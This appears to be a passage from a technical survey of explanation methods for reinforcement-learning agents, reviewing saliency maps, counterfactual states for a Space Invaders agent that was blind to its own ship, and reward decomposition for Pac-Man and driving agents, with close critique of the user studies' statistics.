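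Pong provides a harder case, with a shortcut that nobody planted. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can position its own paddle by watching the opponent's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that trained agents did this. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agents failed even to catch the ball. The agents' maps gave no reason to suspect a shortcut. As Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays properly.

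Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut with a different type of agent, which chooses actions using named quantities such as the distance between two objects. They saw that the vertical distance to the opponent's paddle influenced the agent's decisions, and they corrected this by removing that quantity from the inputs.

### From a highlighted region to a reason

An explanation can identify the hint pixels just by showing where the important information is. Researchers usually want to know what the agent does with that information, and Atrey and colleagues found saliency maps misleading on this question. Of the 46 published claims they reviewed, eight came from Greydanus and colleagues' work on ordinary agents, including the claim that the Space Invaders agent had learned to aim at individual targets. None of the eight came with an experiment to test it.

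The blur itself is part of the problem, because a real game never shows a ball that is sharp in one frame and smeared in the next. The network's response to such a picture may be poor evidence of how it plays. Atrey and colleagues avoided this by changing the game's state and letting the game draw a normal picture. In their Amidar experiments with the displayed score, they compared each change's effect on the agent's points with its effect on the saliency of the score. For maps made by Greydanus and colleagues' method, the correlations were between −0.10 and −0.02, so the maps gave almost no indication of how much the agent's play would suffer.

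Atrey and colleagues recommend writing a claim in three parts: what is salient, what the agent has learned from it, and what the agent does as a result. For the hint agent, the hint pixels are salient, the agent has learned to read the expert's move from them, and it makes that move. Written this way, the claim implies that lighting a different pixel will produce a different move. The survey tested only whether people noticed what was salient.

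Greydanus and colleagues used their maps to debug a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent. The maps suggested that the agent was not tracking the ghosts, so the researchers looked at the rewards and noticed that the agent received no penalty for being caught. They suspected that this was why it failed to avoid ghosts, but did not report testing the explanation by adding a penalty and retraining the agent.

Their suspicion about Pong has held up better. They inferred from the maps that their agent had adapted too closely to one predictable opponent. The later experiments by Delfosse and colleagues confirmed that Pong agents can depend on the opponent, though they involved different agents and a different mechanism. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes exploration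 as their main use with reinforcement-learning agents.

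## A Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship

Olson and colleagues built a Space Invaders agent that lacked information any human player would use, unlike the hint agents in Breakout, which had an extra cue on the screen. The agent had to play normally, because a flaw that people could see in an ordinary video would not test an explanation. It took the researchers several attempts to find a flaw that did not show in the agent's play.

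In Space Invaders, the player moves a laser cannon, usually called the ship, along the bottom of the screen and fires at rows of descending enemies. According to the Farama Foundation's *Space Invaders* page, the game ends when the player loses all their lives to enemy fire or the invaders reach the Earth. Three barriers give the ship some shelter.

### The blind spots that did not work

Olson and colleagues hid different things from the agent during training:

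| Hidden from the agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Half of the screen | The agent stayed in the half it could see |
| The barriers | No change, because the agent learned where the barriers were |
| The bullets | The agent took shelter |
| The enemies | The agent could not play well |
| Its own ship | The agent scored close to the normal agent |

The half-screen agent had such an obvious habit that viewers would have picked it out as the odd one without any explanation. The study could not have measured what an explanation added.

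Hiding the barriers failed for the opposite reason, since it did not change how the agent played. It would also have been a poor standard for checking explanations, because someone who said "this agent knows where the barriers are" would have been wrong according to the settings even though the agent played as if it knew. Placing the barriers at random in each game might have solved the problem, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

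The agent that could not see bullets learned to compensate by staying under cover. A viewer might well attribute this caution to an excessive penalty for dying, as in the fear-water agent. An agent can learn to work around a limitation during training, and the workaround may be easier to see than the limitation itself. Researchers could avoid this by hiding the bullets only after training, but the agent would then face screens unlike any it had learned from and might just play badly.

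An agent that plays badly is no use for testing explanations either. People could have identified the agent from the attempt with hidden enemies by its lack of skill, and the half-trained agents in Amir and Amir's study have the same problem.

Hiding the ship avoided all of these problems, though training took 160 million game steps. The paper doesn't print either agent's score, so readers can't tell how close the two were. People's first impressions offer some evidence of how similar the agents seemed. After watching videos of both, 36 of the 60 participants correctly picked the flawed one, only slightly better than guessing, and none of the 60 could say what was wrong with it.

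The agent could aim without seeing its own ship, perhaps because it could infer roughly where the ship was. Its shots are one likely clue, since they rise from wherever the ship was when it fired. The edges of the screen may be another, because an agent that has moved left for long enough must be at the left-hand edge. One could test this by shifting the ship a little between frames and measuring how long the agent's aim stays off.

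The setting does at least guarantee that the ship's image had no influence on this agent's choices, because a network cannot respond to pixels it never receives. Greydanus and colleagues had no such guarantee for the hint agent.

Choosing a flaw because it doesn't show also has a drawback. A blind spot that barely affects the score matters little to the user, at least while the game stays the same. More important flaws will usually show in the agent's behaviour, and an explanation may be more useful for interpreting that behaviour than for revealing a flaw that doesn't affect it.

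### What makes a state counterfactual

If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and someone asks why it did not take $a'$, the counterfactual state is the most similar scene $s'$ in which it would have done so. With $d$ for the difference between two scenes,

$$s' = \arg\min_{x}\; d(s,x)\quad\text{subject to the agent choosing } a' \text{ in } x$$

To explain the agent's action, an altered image has to differ visibly from the original and look like a possible moment in the game. Simply adjusting the pixels until the action flips can produce a picture that looks identical to the original and so explains nothing, because changes too faint for a person to see are often enough to change a neural network's action.

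Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019) had introduced a method for this two years earlier in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. They imagined a user who would watch a replay before accepting an agent for use, pause at key moments and ask for counterfactual states to check whether the agent had learned what matters on the screen.

### How the generator draws one

The method first trains a network, the generator, to redraw each game frame from the agent's action probabilities in that frame and a short code that describes the frame. Another network, the encoder, produces the code. The code must not contain the same information as the probabilities. Otherwise the generator could redraw the whole frame from the code without using the probabilities, and changing them might not change the picture.

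A third network, the discriminator, polices this. It looks at the code and tries to predict the agent's action probabilities, while the encoder learns to make that impossible. Write $E(s)$ for the code, $\pi(s)$ for the agent's probabilities, $G$ for the generator and $D$ for the discriminator. The discriminator learns to make $\lVert D(E(s)) - \pi(s)\rVert^2$ small, and the encoder and generator learn to make the following quantity small:

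$$\lVert G(E(s),\pi(s)) - s\rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda\,H\big(D(E(s))\big)$$

The first term measures how much the redrawn frame differs from the original. In the second, $H$ is the entropy of the discriminator's predicted action probabilities, which the Frogger study used to find uncertain choices. Space Invaders has six actions, so $H$ ranges from 0, when one action has all the probability, to ln 6, or about 1.79, when all six are equally likely. The encoder does best with a code that retains enough information to redraw the frame but doesn't help the discriminator predict the action.

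The weight $\lambda$ balances these two aims. If it is small, the code keeps some information about the action, and altering the probabilities barely changes the picture. If it is very large, the encoder discards so much information that the generator draws unrealistic frames. The 2019 study used $\lambda = 20$.

Making a counterfactual state then requires a new list of probabilities. Setting the wanted action to 100% would be simple, but the agent rarely produces such a list, and the generator tends to draw strange pictures from unfamiliar input. The method instead starts from the agent's own internal summary of the frame, taken from a late layer of its network, and looks for a similar summary that would lead to the other action. It searches in a compressed version of these summaries, which a further network has learned, because many points in the original space correspond to no real game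 situation. If $z_0$ is the compressed summary of the actual frame and $p(a' \mid z)$ is the probability of the wanted action at point $z$, the search looks for

$$z^* = \arg\min_z\; \lVert z - z_0\rVert^2 + \ln\big(1 - p(a' \mid z)\big)$$

The first term keeps the search close to the starting point, and the second rewards a high probability of $a'$. Here is an invented example for an agent that would otherwise go left:

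| Point | Squared distance | Probability of going right | ln(1 − p) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 5% | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Short move | 0.5 | 60% | −0.92 | −0.42 |
| Long move | 4.0 | 97% | −3.51 | 0.49 |

The short move has the lowest total because it makes going right the most likely action while staying close to the original point. The generator then combines the original frame's code with the action probabilities from the new point to draw the counterfactual state.

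The encoder and compressed space make the pictures more realistic. In the 2019 study, 30 people rated game images for realism on a scale from 1 to 6. Frames from a version without either component averaged 1.93, counterfactual states 4.00 and real frames 4.97. Olson and colleagues report that the difference between counterfactual states and real frames was not statistically significant, but a gap of almost a whole point is little evidence that people saw no difference. Some pictures also had visible mistakes, such as vanished shots or, in one from the submarine game Seaquest, two submarines.

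### Why a ship that never moves gives the flaw away

A normal agent might go left when the nearest enemy is to the left of its ship and right when the enemy is to the right. A code that recorded both positions would reveal the action, so the encoder has to leave at least one of them vague. The generator uses the action probabilities to fill in the missing information. To change the action from "left" to "right", it can move the enemy to the right or the ship to the left, and over a series of pictures it will probably do both.

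A blind agent might go left whenever most of the enemies are on the left of the screen. The ship's position does not affect that choice, so the encoder can record exactly where the ship is, and the generator can leave it there and move the enemies instead. Across many pictures, the enemies shift and disappear while the ship stays put, so an attentive viewer can infer that the ship is irrelevant to this agent.

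The evidence is that the ship does not move, so one picture is not enough. Suppose the normal agent's ship moves in 40% of its counterfactual states. The chance that it stays still in all five of five pictures is then 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and for ten pictures it is 0.6%. Other objects that rarely change could also look irrelevant. For example, a viewer who noticed that the barriers also stayed in place might reasonably have named them as the missing object.

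The reasoning also has a gap, because the generator learns from recorded play and nobody moves the ship to see how the agent responds. An agent that goes left whenever the enemies are on the left will often be on the left itself, so its ship's position helps to predict its next action even though it cannot see the ship. The discriminator could learn this connection, and the encoder would then have to hide the ship's position. As a result, the ship might move in the pictures after all.

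This does not seem to have happened in practice. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, applied the method and a newer one of their own to the same two Space Invaders agents. In their published examples, both methods sometimes alter the normal agent's ship, but neither moves the flawed agent's ship, even though the researchers asked for the opposite of its original action.

### What 60 people could tell

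The 2019 study had asked people only whether they felt they understood the agent. After seeing the counterfactual states, 15 of the 30 participants rated their understanding higher than before, eight rated it lower and seven did not change their rating (p = 0.098). Olson and colleagues acknowledged that an objective measure would be better, but doubted that asking people to predict the agent's next action was the right one, since an agent's choices can be counter-intuitive even to people who have seen an explanation. With the blind agent, they could ask a question that had a definite answer.

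In the 2021 study, Olson and colleagues told 60 people that one of two agents had a faulty sensor. The participants watched videos of both agents and said which one they thought had the fault. Half of them then saw generated counterfactual states. The others saw the most similar real frames from recorded play in which the agent had taken a different action. Everyone then answered again and tried to name what the agent could not see.

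| Explanation | Right agent, videos only | Right agent, with explanation | Named the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Nearest real frames | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |

Someone guessing would have picked the right object 12.5% of the time. Five correct answers out of 30 is consistent with guessing, which would yield five or more about a third of the time. Eighteen is far more than luck could explain. If anything, 12.5% is too high an estimate for guessing, because nobody thought of the ship after seeing only the videos.

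Even under the least favourable assumptions, more people chose the right agent with generated images, as 13 switched to it and three switched away. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The survey about the hint agents does not provide similarly strong evidence.

Unlike the hint-pixel survey, this study had a comparison group. People in that group saw real frames and had the same opportunity to reconsider their answers, but they did not improve. The difference between the groups' final answers, 27 correct against 14, would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. Practice or a second look is therefore unlikely to explain the gain.

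Real frames helped so little because each one comes from another moment in the game, when the ship, the enemies and the bullets have usually all moved. The viewer can't tell which of these differences changed the agent's action. Generated images can keep the rest of the scene unchanged, even in combinations that never occurred in play. Realism was clearly not what people needed most, since real frames are perfectly realistic.

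People found it easier to recognise the flawed agent than to diagnose its flaw. At least nine of the 27 people who chose the right agent after seeing generated images did not name the ship. Some of them may have noticed only that the two agents' pictures looked different. The 60% is the more relevant result for a developer who has to repair an agent.

### A significant gain that was not a gain

According to the paper's text, the nearest real frames also significantly improved people's ability to pick out the flawed agent (p = 0.0009). The paper's table contradicts this. Correct answers fell from 19 to 14, "can't tell" answers rose from two to seven, and wrong answers stayed at nine.

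The p-value probably comes from a chi-squared test that treats the first set of answers as the expected counts:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(14-19)^2}{19} + \frac{(9-9)^2}{9} + \frac{(7-2)^2}{2} \approx 1.3 + 0 + 12.5 = 13.8$$

With three possible answers, this gives p = 0.00099986, which is 0.0009 when truncated rather than rounded to four decimal places. Nearly all of the total comes from the "can't tell" answers. The test is sensitive to any change in the pattern of answers, whether people have become better, worse or just less sure. It is also unreliable when an expected count is as low as two.

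The real frames seem to have made people more doubtful, but they may not have made answers less accurate, because a net loss of five correct answers could easily be chance. Even if five people abandoned the right answer and nobody switched to it, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The mistake does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation, but a reader who trusted the text would believe that both had worked.

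### A different setting for the flawed agent

A more serious problem is that Olson and colleagues changed one of the generator's settings for the flawed agent only. The two sets of pictures that people in the study compared therefore differed in both the agent and the settings. Settings in a method like this affect what the pictures show. The weight $\lambda$, for example, affects how much of a scene changes at all, and the clue that people needed was that something did not change.

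When Huber and colleagues ran the method with the published code, its pictures left 94% of pixel values unchanged for the flawed agent and 89% for the normal one. This smaller overall change might partly explain why the ship stayed in place in the flawed agent's pictures.

Results from their newer method suggest that the still ship does reflect the agent's blindness. The method left about the same share of values untouched for both agents (96% and 97%), yet it still kept the flawed agent's ship in place while sometimes altering the normal agent's. But the evidence is a small set of example pictures, and nobody has counted how often the ship moves for each agent. The direct check would be to train generators for both agents with both settings and make that count. If the normal agent's ship also stopped moving under the flawed agent's setting, people in the study could have been responding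 to the setting.

### What people knew in advance

It helped the participants a good deal to know that only one of the two agents had a fault, and that the fault affected what the agent could see. A developer checking a new agent knows none of this. The fault might lie in the rewards or the training, or there might be no fault. Without an agent known to be free of the fault for comparison, a ship that never moves is also a much weaker clue, because the developer doesn't know how often it should move.

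Like the hint-pixel survey, the study included no pair of sound agents, so it could not measure false alarms. This matters because the method's pictures contain drawing errors. If small shots vanish because the generator draws them badly, a viewer may conclude that the agent bases its actions on the shots.

People may also need coaching to understand counterfactual states. In the 2019 study, participants found the idea unfamiliar, and an in-person guided tutorial helped clear up their confusion. It is unclear how well people would understand the pictures alone.

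### Do the pictures change the agent's mind?

By definition, the agent should take a different action in a counterfactual state, but the method does not ensure this. The search finds action probabilities that favour the new action, and the generator produces an image to go with them. No step in training runs the agent on that image and corrects the generator if the agent takes some other action.

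Huber and colleagues fed the pictures back to the two agents. The normal agent took the intended action for 18% of them and the flawed agent for 17%, about the same as picking one of the six actions at random. The test was somewhat unfair, because the agents are designed to take four successive frames as input and instead received the same picture four times. But the newer method reached 70% and 53% under the same conditions, so the repeated frames cannot be the main cause of the low rates.

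In another re-test, reported in *SAFE-RL* (2024), the method changed the agent's action in every Space Invaders test case, but its pictures kept repeating the same scenes. A stock scene may well make the agent act differently, but it is not a small change to the moment the user asked about. The two re-tests showed different failures, and in neither did the method reliably produce what the definition requires.

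Huber and colleagues suggest that such pictures could help 27 of 30 people because the method is good at separating what matters to the agent's action from what does not, whether or not the final picture produces the intended action. To spot the blind agent, people only had to notice which object stayed the same, without having to believe that the agent would really go right if two particular enemies were missing. The study is good evidence that the pictures can reveal an ignored object, but almost no evidence that they correctly show what would have changed a given decision.

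That distinction limits how far the result extends to other faults. An agent with a badly chosen reward may see every object on the screen and respond wrongly to all of them, so a viewer who looks for something that never moves will find nothing. Huber and colleagues consider withheld information a less natural way to make agents differ than changed rewards, and point out that it lets people succeed without analysing an agent's strategy. Few others have studied the question. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* found only five methods that explain agents through counterfactual states. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) observe in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* that researchers had previously applied counterfactuals in reinforcement learning only to simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

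## Driving and Pac-Man agents with reweighted rewards

Agents that can see everything on the screen can still differ because they are rewarded for different things. Sequeira and Gervasio used this difference once, in the fear-water agent, but two linked studies based every comparison on it. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) compared policy summaries with saliency maps, using three Pac-Man agents trained for the purpose. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues) later replaced the saliency maps with reward decomposition and added simulated drivers.

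### Three Pac-Man agents, one of which feared ghosts

The game is Atari's Ms. Pac-Man, which both studies call Pacman. The player moves through a maze and eats pills worth 10 points each. Four larger power pills are worth 50 points each and turn the ghosts blue for a short time. A ghost normally kills the player, but the player can eat successive blue ghosts for 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points. A cherry that appears now and then is worth 100 points.

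The regular agent's reward was the rise in the game score divided by ten, so a normal pill was worth 1. The power-pill agent earned a reward only for power pills. Its program detected them by a score rise of 50 to 99 points in one step, which allows for the normal pill the player always eats just beforehand. The fear-ghosts agent had the default rewards plus −100 whenever a ghost ate it. All three trained for 5 million steps.

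Only the fear-ghosts agent had a penalty for dying, but the others also had a reason to avoid ghosts, because a dead player earns nothing more. Suppose an agent would collect another 120 points of reward if it survived. By being eaten, the regular agent loses 120 points and the fear-ghosts agent loses 220. Viewers therefore had to notice that one agent avoided ghosts more strongly than another that also avoided them.

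Huber and colleagues made their saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the Q-value of the chosen action and works back through the network to the pixels, dividing the value at each layer among the neurons that contributed to it. Their version follows only the strongest contributor through most of the image-processing layers, so the map highlights a few small areas instead of much of the maze.

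The researchers recruited 133 people through Mechanical Turk and assigned them to four groups. Two groups watched clips of random moments and two watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. For each type of clip, one group also saw saliency maps overlaid in green. Every video contained five clips. In the first task, participants described each agent's strategy and picked, from a list of six, up to three objects that mattered most to it. They gained a point for each right object and lost half a point or a whole point for each wrong one. In the second task, they saw two agents and chose one to play on their behalf. The right answer was the agent with the higher average game score over 10,000 recorded steps.

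| Clips | Mean score for choosing objects | Correct choices of the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random, with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of clips mattered most. On the object task, the rank-biserial correlation in favour of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was 0.34 without maps (p = 0.008) and 0.58 with them (p = 0.00003). If every person in the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group is paired with every person in the comparison group, this correlation is the share of pairs in which the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV participant scored higher minus the share in which the other participant did. On the task of choosing the better agent, the correlation was 0.30 without maps (p = 0.014) and 0.13 with them, which is not statistically significant.

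Saliency maps produced no significant improvement on either task. They may have harmed performance on one measure, since the object score of people who watched random clips was half as high with maps as without. The published p-value for this comparison, 0.965, comes from a one-sided test for improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. This evidence of harm is weak, about as weak as the evidence that maps helped people who watched random clips choose the better agent (one-sided p = 0.062).

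Several things could explain the maps' poor results. The green areas moved with the video and were hard to follow, and fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers mentioned them. In pilot studies, some people admired an agent whose attention was spread over the maze, though it hadn't yet learned what was important. The maps changed when Huber and colleagues randomised the network's weights, as they should, but they hardly distinguished one action from another, so they couldn't show why an agent turned left instead of right.

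### The maps and their answer key

The maps looked more helpful when people described the agents' strategies. Among those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, people who also had maps averaged 2.13 points for their descriptions, against 1.50 for people without maps (p = 0.088). The gain came mainly from people who wrote that the agent concentrated on the area around Pac-Man.

For all three agents, the answer key gave a point for this observation. Two of the researchers who trained the agents wrote the key before the study began, but they report no separate test of whether the agents depended on that area, such as altering it and checking whether the action changed. The maps also highlight that area, so a viewer could earn the point by describing the map, even if the map was wrong about the agent.

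Changing an agent's reward is an awkward way to test saliency maps, because two agents may watch the same patch of maze for different reasons, one to find power pills and the other to escape ghosts, and their maps will look alike. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that saliency maps might be better suited to agents that differ in something other than their goals. They also infer that their agents were not paying direct attention to their goals, since the maps did not help people tell the goals apart. That inference assumes that the maps were accurate and that people could read them, both of which were in doubt.

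### Splitting a driver's Q-value

Reward decomposition is a more natural partner for agents with different rewards. It needs a reward function that is already a sum of parts, one for each kind of reward $c$. The network then learns a separate Q-value for each part, and the agent takes the action with the highest total:

$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_{c} R_c(s,a,s'), \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

The parts share most of one neural network and separate only near the output, where each has its own "head". Van Seijen and colleagues designed this architecture in 2017 to make learning faster, and in 2019 Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed showing people the parts as a bar chart. The split seems to do little harm to performance. In a check on the simulated motorway, an agent with three heads earned an average reward of 39 and an ordinary one earned 38.

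Septon and colleagues trained four drivers on this motorway, which had four lanes and 30 other vehicles. Each driver trained for 2,000 runs of at most 80 steps.

| Driver | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-hand lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Each driver lost 3 points if it crashed, and the crash ended the run. The first three drivers have the same settings as the three that Amitai and colleagues later used to test clips of alternative outcomes.

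Suppose the Good Citizen is one lane away from the right-hand lane, which is free, and there is a slow car ahead. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Action | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-hand lane | Total Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move left | 9 | 4 | 38 | 51 |
| Carry on | 7 | 3 | 46 | 56 |
| Move right | 10 | 3 | 62 | 75 |
| Speed up | 6 | 6 | 40 | 52 |
| Slow down | 7 | 2 | 47 | 56 |

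The driver moves right because that action has the highest total, 75. Moving right scores 19 points more than carrying on, of which 16 come from being in the right-hand lane and 3 from changing lanes. An observer can conclude that the driver moved mainly to be in the right-hand lane rather than to collect the small reward for changing lanes.

To see why the agent chose an action, people need to compare its bars with those for the other actions. If the right-hand lane contributed 60 to every action, its bar would be the tallest each time but would not affect the decision. On the motorway, people saw bars for all five actions and could compare them. In Pac-Man, they saw bars only for the action the agent chose, because several joystick moves do the same thing there. Those bars showed the agent's expected rewards, but not why it chose that move over the others.

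The motorway bars also left out crashes, since each of the three heads covered one positive reward. A driver might brake to avoid a collision, but no bar would show that reason. The penalty of 3 understates how much a crash matters, because a crash also ends the run, so a driver that expects another 70 points loses 73 by crashing.

The bars may also add up to more reward than the agent can earn. Septon and colleagues update each head individually in training. If each head's values therefore assume that the driver will take the actions that head rates highest from then on, the bars describe futures that can't all happen. Suppose the Good Citizen is one lane from the right and the discount factor is 0.9, ignoring speed and the limit on steps. The right-hand-lane head's value is 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80, for moving over and staying there. The lane-changing head's value is 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, for changing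 lanes at every step. These total 110, but the best the driver can do is move right once and stay, which earns 83. The agent compares these totals when it acts, so the bars accurately show its calculation, but they are a less reliable forecast of what it will earn.

Someone also has to decide how to split the reward into parts. *Integrating Policy Summaries* used the game's own categories, but many reward functions are a single block of code. *TalkToAgent* (2025) asks a language model to split such code into named components. The names then become part of the explanation, and a badly chosen split could mislead people even if every number was correct.

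### Why the smallest reward won

For Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues started with rewards of 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill, 20, 40, 80 and 160 for successive blue ghosts, and −10 for dying. They then gave each kind of reward a weight:

| Kind of reward | Normal Pill Agent | Power Pill Agent | Blue Ghost Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pills | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Power pills | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
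| Blue ghosts | 1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Dying | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The Normal Pill Agent, which has no special weighting, pursued normal pills most, power pills next and blue ghosts least, even though the first blue ghost is worth 20 normal pills. The maze contains so many normal pills that together they outweigh everything else.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that an agent eats 150 normal pills and all four power pills in a game, and catches one blue ghost in every second game. These counts are invented, and the calculation leaves out deaths and the discount factor. If each weight simply multiplies its reward, the average totals per game are:

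| Agent | Normal pills | Power pills | Blue ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Pill Agent | 150 | 20 | 10 |
| Power Pill Agent | 1.5 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Blue Ghost Agent | 15 | 2 | 100 |

An agent's preference therefore depends on the size of a reward, how often the agent can get it, and the agent's skill. For example, an agent that learned to catch four ghosts after every power pill would have a very different first row. A designer can't read the preference from the settings, because they don't include the agent's opportunities or skill.

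Before the experiment, the researchers observed each Pac-Man agent's actions and Q-values over several full games to determine its preferences, which they used as the answer key. They reported that the Power Pill Agent preferred power pills and had no preference between normal pills and blue ghosts, while the Blue Ghost Agent preferred blue ghosts, then normal pills, then power pills.

Septon and colleagues report that the Blue Ghost Agent's Q-values for blue ghosts and normal pills differed only slightly. That is surprising, because its reward for the first ghost should be 2,000 times its reward for a pill. If the agent ate 150 pills per game, an illustrative figure, its total rewards from ghosts and pills would be equal only if it caught a ghost about once in 13 games. Either the agent was poor at catching blue ghosts, or something else in its training shrank the difference.

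The two studies also differ on what an agent with ordinary rewards does. Huber and colleagues gave people a point for writing that the regular agent made ghosts blue or ate them, and nothing for writing that it ate normal pills. In the later study, the unweighted agent had nearly the same rewards, but the answer key ranked normal pills first and blue ghosts last. The later agent had a small penalty for dying and a network with several heads, so the two may have learned different strategies. But a viewer who correctly described one agent would have lost marks for saying the same about the other, and this would be hard to predict from the reward functions.

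People who look only at reward functions often misjudge them. In an experiment in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants picked the reward functions they thought would lead to better policies. When they saw only the functions, they were right 65% of the time on average, and 55% of participants did no better than chance. When they had a measure of how well each function agreed with a person's preferences between examples of behaviour, the average rose to 93%.

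*Integrating Policy Summaries* ranks the drivers' preferences by reward size and describes no check like the one for Pac-Man. The same problem could arise, because a driver earns one reward by changing lanes and another by being in a particular lane. Suppose traffic lets Dazed and Confused change lanes once every four steps, and it spends half its time in the right-hand lane. It then earns an average of 2 points per step from changing lanes and 2.5 from being in the right-hand lane, although the reward for changing lanes is 8 and the reward for the right-hand lane is 5. Someone who concluded from its bars that it valued the right-hand lane more would be marked wrong.

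### Clips, bars or both

Septon and colleagues tested their explanations in two separate studies, one for each game. They recruited 164 people for each and kept 127 for the motorway and 159 for Pac-Man, after removing those who failed an attention check or answered too quickly. Again there were four groups:

- video clips of randomly chosen moments
- video clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS
- still images of random moments, with reward bars
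- still images of the HIGHLIGHTS moments, with reward bars

People saw eight moments per driving agent or five per Pac-Man agent. For each pair of rewards, they said which one the agent prioritized, or that it prioritized both equally. Random guessing among the three answers would be right about a third of the time.

Reward bars improved accuracy in both games, whether the program chose moments at random or with HIGHLIGHTS. The p-values ranged from 0.014 to 0.018 on the motorway and were all below 0.001 in Pac-Man. HIGHLIGHTS clips beat random clips in Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not on the motorway, where the researchers think behaviour may vary too little for the choice of clips to matter. When people had reward bars, using HIGHLIGHTS instead of random clips made no significant difference overall in either game.

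The paper reports no effect sizes, but they can be estimated from its test statistics. The rank-biserial correlation for adding bars is about 0.3 on the motorway and probably between 0.5 and 0.7 in Pac-Man, which suggests that the bars had a moderate effect on judgments of the drivers and a large one on judgments of the Pac-Man agents. For using HIGHLIGHTS instead of random clips in Pac-Man, the correlation is about 0.4. These figures are approximate because the sizes of the four groups also have to be inferred.

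The researchers single out two agents whose preferences were close together. The table gives the share of correct answers for each:

| Explanation | Fast and Furious | Blue Ghost Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars | 55% | 31% |

They take these cases as a sign that HIGHLIGHTS and reward bars work well together when the difference is small, but the evidence is thin. For Fast and Furious, the 95% confidence interval is 41% to 69% with both and 34% to 54% with bars at random moments, so the intervals overlap considerably. For the Blue Ghost Agent, adding bars to HIGHLIGHTS moments raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

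The Blue Ghost results are also no better than guessing in any group. People who saw random clips did much worse than guessing, so the clips must have led many of them to a particular wrong answer. The mistakes of people who saw bars were more understandable. If the bars for ghosts and pills were nearly the same height, "cares about both the same" was a sensible reply, but it was wrong according to the answer key.

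As in several of the earlier studies, satisfaction was a poor guide to accuracy. Satisfaction ratings on the motorway did not differ between the groups. In Pac-Man, people who saw random clips gave an average rating of 4.93 out of 7. The other three groups averaged between 5.34 and 5.39, even though those with bars understood the agents' preferences considerably better than those with only HIGHLIGHTS clips.

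The groups with bars also saw still images, while the other groups saw video. Septon and colleagues chose stills because people in the earlier study had found moving saliency maps hard to follow. Stills hide an agent's movements, so the bars probably succeeded despite the format. But no group saw stills without bars, or bars with video, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

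### Did the bars give away the answer?

In both games, participants had to say which kind of reward an agent prioritised. Reward bars show how much of each kind the agent expects, so participants who saw them could name the taller bar without thinking about the agent's behaviour, while those who watched clips had to infer the preference from what the agent did. One participant said that "the graph clearly shows the preference for normal pills". The published version of the study concedes that the task may have particularly suited reward decomposition, but it raises this to explain why HIGHLIGHTS added so little.

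The overlap was greater in Pac-Man, where the researchers consulted the agents' Q-values to write the answer key and the bars displayed the same kind of Q-values. If those values misrepresented an agent, the key and the explanation could be wrong in the same way, and people would be marked correct for repeating the error. The researchers also based the key on the agents' actions in full games, which makes it partly independent of the Q-values, but the study can't show how independent.

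Even with bars, only about half of people got the right answer for Fast and Furious. In the later experiments by Amitai and colleagues, people who had only reward decomposition were right slightly less than half the time. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023), an early report on that work, mentions that people could also answer that the agent was indifferent. Guessing would therefore have been right about 33% of the time there too, so the bars probably helped, but modestly.

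People may have made mistakes because they misread the bars, perhaps by comparing actions instead of rewards, or because they read the bars correctly but the taller one didn't match the answer key, as in the example of Dazed and Confused. Scoring an imaginary participant who always names the reward with the larger total across the images could distinguish these explanations. A perfect score would mean that the bars show the correct answer and people misread them, while a low score would mean that the bars and the answer key measure different things. Neither study of the drivers reports such a score, though calculating it would require no new participants.

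A fairer comparison of bars and clips would test people on something that neither shows directly. For example, people could predict what a driving agent will do when the right-hand lane is full of slow lorries, or how its driving would change if the reward for speed doubled. Bars would then help only if they gave people an understanding they could apply to a new case.

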